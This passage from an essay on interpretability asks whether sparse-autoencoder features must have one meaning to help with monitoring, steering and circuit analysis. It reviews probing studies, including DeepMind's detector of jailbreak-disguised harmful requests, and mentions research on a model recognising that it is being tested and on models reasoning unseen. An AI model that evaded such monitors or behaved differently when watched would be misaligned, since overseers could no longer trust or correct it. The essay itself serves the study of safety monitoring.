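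There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but they may not represent everything this way. A program that repeats a step ten times might keep a counter. The counter has one meaning, but it matches nothing in the program's input or output, so it makes sense only to someone who knows about the loop. If a network has directions like this, they meet the causal definition of single meaning but can't be understood on their own.

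A system's behavior can also reflect knowledge that isn't represented in any one place, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. A chess program might choose a move because of a search through thousands of continuations, and no single number inside it would represent that reason. Similarly, if a language model pursued a goal only through the combined effect of many habits, a list of its features might not include the goal.

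A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the positions and evaluations inside the chess search may each have a clear meaning. A decomposition would then supply the pieces of an explanation, and researchers would still have to work out how they combine. Bricken and colleagues accept this and call decomposition "just the beginning" of the work. For example, researchers can learn from the Arabic feature where the model stores the information that a text is in Arabic, but not whether the model identifies Arabic from the alphabet alone or also from the grammar.

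The interpretability researcher Sam Marks doubts that anyone needs a complete decomposition. In a 2025 online discussion, Marks granted that people who were counting on enumerative safety should be disappointed in SAEs. But Marks expects exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability to be little more useful than the vague, approximate kind, and thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, the vague kind should already be useful.

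I would separate finding a problem from ruling one out. A single feature that reliably fires when a model deceives someone would be valuable even if the other features in the dictionary had no clear meaning. But we could conclude very little from not finding one, since even Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary lacked features for about 40% of the London boroughs that the model could name. The first premise is therefore much more plausible for safety guarantees than for discovering problems.

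### Reading a part that has several meanings

Taken literally, the second premise is true of Bricken and colleagues' four-topic neuron, but researchers usually know more about a text than the fact that one neuron fired. In Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits, for example, the task made clear which of a neuron's meanings applied.

Other features can also show which of a feature's meanings applies. Suppose one feature fires on Arabic text or HTTP requests, and another fires on Arabic text or DNA. If both fire, the text is probably Arabic, although neither feature alone would show this.

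A few features with mixed meanings are manageable when the context is known, but a dictionary made entirely of them would be little better than the neurons. Ten features that are each on or off have 1,024 possible patterns, so a network could in principle give each of 1,000 concepts its own pattern. A person would then have to learn 1,000 patterns to understand ten features, when the decomposition was supposed to remove the need to track so many states.

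### Why training can favour mixed meanings

The argument describes what researchers need, but training may not produce it. Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron model, from the opening section, shows why. It has four equally common contexts, A to D, and the neuron can fire on one or two of them.

The last column of the table shows the results with squared error instead of cross-entropy, comparing the predicted probabilities with 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others.

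| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A alone | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 | ¾ × [(2/3)² + 2 × (1/3)²] = 0.5 |
| A or B | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5 |

The mixed neuron achieves a lower loss than the single-meaning neuron under cross-entropy, even without superposition. The two have equal loss under squared error, and Bricken and colleagues note that squared error favours the single-meaning solution in some settings.

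The result also depends on how common the contexts are. If A made up half of the text and B, C and D a sixth each, the loss would be ½ ln 3, or about 0.55, if the neuron fired on A alone, and about 0.61 if it fired on A or B. The neuron is most useful in this model when it fires half of the time. A neuron that fires only on a rare context can therefore lower the loss by firing on more contexts, and most concepts that people care about are rare.

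For language models, this means preventing superposition isn't enough to give every neuron one meaning. It doesn't mean that training must always mix meanings. The sparse networks of Gao and colleagues and of Korznikov and colleagues had much more readable neurons than ordinary networks do.

The calculation doesn't settle the question for extracted features. Researchers train SAEs with squared error on a finished network's activity, which puts a different pressure on the SAE than on the network. Merging concepts that often occur together can reduce the SAE's error, as Mencattini and colleagues showed. No decomposition can separate inputs that produce the same activity. If the model's only neuron has the same activity on A and on B, an SAE receives the same number in both cases, and "A or B" is the finest distinction the model makes. In a real layer, other neurons may carry information that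 distinguishes A from B, in which case an SAE has a chance of recovering separate features.

### Do more interpretable features steer better?

The third premise can be tested. If safe intervention depends on understanding the parts, SAEs with more interpretable features should be better for steering.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They gave each SAE an automated interpretability score and a steering score based on AxBench's grades for 100 concepts. They then compared all 4,005 pairs of SAEs with Kendall's tau, which in the absence of ties is

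τ = (pairs in the same order on both scores − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

The correlation (τ) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. It was 0.54 with about 50 features active on each token and −0.22 with about 520. The negative value could easily be chance, because there were only 15 SAEs at each level.

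To find the best features for steering in each SAE, Wang and colleagues then raised one feature at a time and measured the change in the average log-probability of the model's most likely next tokens. Keeping only the features that caused a large change improved the steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen 2.5 3B, and from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma 2 9B. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because the team tried several subsets of features and kept the best one for each SAE.

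They report that the link with interpretability disappeared after this selection, with a τ of −0.07. But this τ is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage improvement, not its final steering score. An SAE that goes from 0.10 to 0.30 improves by 200%, while one that goes from 0.20 to 0.40 improves by only 100% but still has the higher final score. This result therefore doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best steering features.

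The τ of 0.30 is also limited as evidence, because a feature with several meanings can still have a high interpretability score. The study is decent evidence against choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score, but only indirect evidence about whether a feature must have one meaning to be useful.

### Features against plain probes

Researchers can test how useful SAE features are for monitoring by comparing them with a linear probe trained directly on the model's activity. Training doesn't require the probe's direction to have one meaning. The direction can mix dozens of concepts, as long as the mixture separates the labelled examples.

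Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made this comparison on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used the activity of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average strengths differed most between the two classes and trained a classifier on those.

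One study tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had other tools. For each task, the researchers used validation data to choose the best of five standard methods, then measured its performance on test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options. With plenty of clean data, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but average test performance fell slightly.

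The researchers expected SAE features to help more under difficult conditions, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should find it harder to fit noise. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, and data with up to half the training labels flipped. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these settings.

On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, plain logistic regression generally did better. In one of these tasks, detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature was almost perfect in English, with an AUC of 0.99 (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one). On French translations of the test texts, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature doesn't fire on the French phrase.

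The feature may have failed because it had a single, very narrow meaning, the English phrase "living room", when the task required the broader concept. Mixed meaning didn't cause the failure. A feature with one clear meaning can therefore still be a poor monitor.

One apparent success for SAEs also shrank when tested against a stronger baseline. Taking each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text, instead of its strength on the last token, raised the share of tasks that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the SAE probes now used the whole text, while the baselines still used one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, a post about the project, the researchers describe this as a pattern in which they were misled by promising SAE results that disappeared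 once they found a strong baseline.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied one task in more depth in 2025. They wanted to detect users who ask a chatbot for something harmful, even when they disguise the request with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safety training. They trained on some jailbreaks and tested on others. They also included harmless requests that mention harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters.

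The linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the new jailbreaks and data. The best single SAE feature was much worse and couldn't separate even the training examples. Probes that used around 20 features did well on texts like the training set but noticeably worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new data than a probe on the original activations, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information.

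Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. The SAE may have missed the concept or learned it badly. Or the model may have no simple concept of harmful intent, so any good detector has to combine many things. In that case, requiring a feature with one meaning would make the monitor worse. They also note that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because they had used SAE features to find and remove misleading patterns in the data before training the probe.

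Marks objected that experiments like these don't test the main claims about SAEs. Even a perfect decomposition might not produce better classifiers, because the experiments also assume that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Another reader in the discussion suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. An SAE feature could then match the model's concept and still do worse on the benchmark. Predicting whether the model will refuse a request would be a fairer test. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that they need to detect harmful intent, so if probes can find it and SAEs can't, that counts against SAEs as practical tools.

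Marks prefers tests in which a person has to use a feature's meaning. Suppose a classifier has learned to identify people's professions partly from their gender, and no labelled data is available that separates the two. A person can read the descriptions of the features the classifier uses and remove the ones about gender. A plain probe doesn't allow this without gender labels, and a misleading description could lead the person to remove the wrong feature. This is the best case I know of for the third premise. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well on the task where researchers tried this method, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

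### Robustness and single meaning

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Beyond Interpretability* that single-meaning features make models more accurate under difficult conditions. They trained image classifiers on ordinary features, SAE features, and features from a network trained to allow only non-negative feature strengths, which tends to make each feature respond to images from one class. They replaced a growing share of the training labels with wrong ones. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of images in 100 classes.

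| Wrong labels | Ordinary features | SAE features | Non-negative features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

The non-negative features gave no benefit when the labels were clean, but they were 13.7 points better when 90% of the labels were wrong. Zhang and colleagues also found gains when they added noise to the images and when they fine-tuned the network on a few examples. After this fine-tuning, the single-meaning version fitted its training examples less closely but did better on new ones, which suggests that it was less prone to memorising accidental details of the training examples.

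Kantamneni and colleagues found no such benefit with noisy labels, but the two tests differ in how much information the noisy labels retain. With 100 classes and 90% of labels wrong, the correct label is still about 11 times as common as any particular wrong one (10% against 0.9%). With two classes and half of the labels flipped, the labels contain no information. The studies also used different kinds of data and different baselines.

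The features that did better in the image result had single meanings, but they were also sparse and non-negative, and either of those properties could reduce overfitting by itself. The result therefore doesn't show that having a single meaning caused the improvement. A fair test would compare features that are equally sparse but differ in how many meanings they have.

*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related dispute about whether single-meaning neurons make language models better or worse. Earlier work had suggested that larger models have fewer of these neurons and that training should discourage them. Yan and colleagues found no consistent relationship with size among GPT-2 models. They also found that training a model on human preferences raised their indicators of single meaning, and that encouraging single meaning during training improved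 the results.

One of the indicators is how much the model's activity differs between inputs, measured by cosine similarity. This measure can't distinguish single-meaning neurons from mixed ones, because rotating all of the activity in a layer would make every neuron a mixture of the old ones without changing the cosine similarity between the activity on any two inputs. The improvement may be real, but it is weak evidence for the value of single-meaning neurons.

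### What the laboratories now work on

Smith and colleagues stopped prioritising basic research on SAEs because of the probing results, other negative results, and known problems such as absorption and low sensitivity. In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave the example of Anthropic's research on whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested, where simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

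Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Its main goal used to be to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may miss problems. This makes monitoring internal activity more urgent.

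Some of Anthropic's newer methods don't start from a dictionary of features. The J++ lens, which Anthropic described in October 2026, uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text. A translation can mention several things at once, so the question of whether each part has one meaning hardly arises, but researchers still have to check that the text is accurate.

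Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring puzzling behaviour, and Anthropic called them "a valuable tool" in a research note published in June 2026. But a complete decomposition is no longer either team's main aim, so the first premise matters less to their work.

### A monitor

When a feature is used as a monitor, the harm from a second meaning depends on how often that meaning comes up. Suppose a company uses one feature to flag conversations about a dangerous topic. Out of every million conversations, 100 are about that topic. The feature fires on 90 of those and on 1,000 others. The table shows what happens if the feature also fires on an unrelated subject.

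| Second meaning | Extra false alarms | Total alarms | Correct alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| A rare chess opening | 10 | 1,100 | 8.2% |
| Cookery | 20,000 | 21,090 | 0.43% |

Even if the feature has only one meaning, more than nine in ten alarms are false because the topic is so rare. A second meaning makes almost no difference if it is the chess opening. But if the feature also responds to cookery, the monitor is useless to a team that reads every flagged conversation, because at two minutes each the reading would grow from 36 hours to about 700.

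A second check can raise the share of alarms that are correct. Suppose a language model reads the flagged conversations, dismisses 99% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the correct ones. The cookery feature then leaves about 210 false alarms and 86 correct ones, so 29% of its remaining alarms are correct, compared with about 90% for the single-meaning feature. But no later check can recover the 10 dangerous conversations on which the feature never fired. Sensitivity therefore matters most for a first-stage monitor, and specificity matters most if an alarm automatically blocks the user.

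### A steering handle

For steering, a feature's causal effect matters most, and it has to be selective. Steering adds the feature's direction to the model's activity regardless of when the feature fires. The feature could fire on ten unrelated subjects and still work well if its direction has one effect. But if the direction promotes both Arabic script and HTTP requests, the model may write either.

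Multiple meanings are a bigger problem for ablation, because it acts wherever the feature is active. Removing the four-topic neuron to stop a model from writing Korean could also make the model worse at writing citations. Researchers could limit the damage by removing the neuron only on Korean text, but they would then need another way to recognise Korean.

### A circuit diagram

A diagram of how a model performs one task should consist of parts that have a causal effect on that task, and include nearly all of them. Many of these parts can have more than one meaning, as long as only one of each part's meanings occurs in the texts the diagram covers. For example, Arora and colleagues' neuron with separate roles in English and in Spanish and Portuguese is not a problem in a diagram of English grammar, but it would be in a diagram of translation.

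Readers can tolerate only a few features with more than one meaning when the task doesn't determine which meaning applies. If a diagram has 20 parts and each could mean either of two things, it has 2²⁰ possible readings, or about a million.

### A search for unknown concepts

Mixed meanings are the biggest problem, and specificity matters most, when a researcher is searching for something unexpected. The researcher has no labelled examples and no particular behaviour to test, only the texts on which a feature fires. Suppose 95% of a feature's firings are on cookery and 5% are on a worrying pattern that nobody knew about. Someone who reads 20 random firings has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing only cookery. If the worrying pattern produces only weak firings, someone who reads only the strongest examples will miss it.

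Low sensitivity does much less harm, because a few clear examples are enough to suggest a hypothesis. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to fire on question marks, and found that only their harmless set contained questions. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished human writing from ChatGPT's with an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation, and discovered that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop. They later found the same flaw with an ordinary probe by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.
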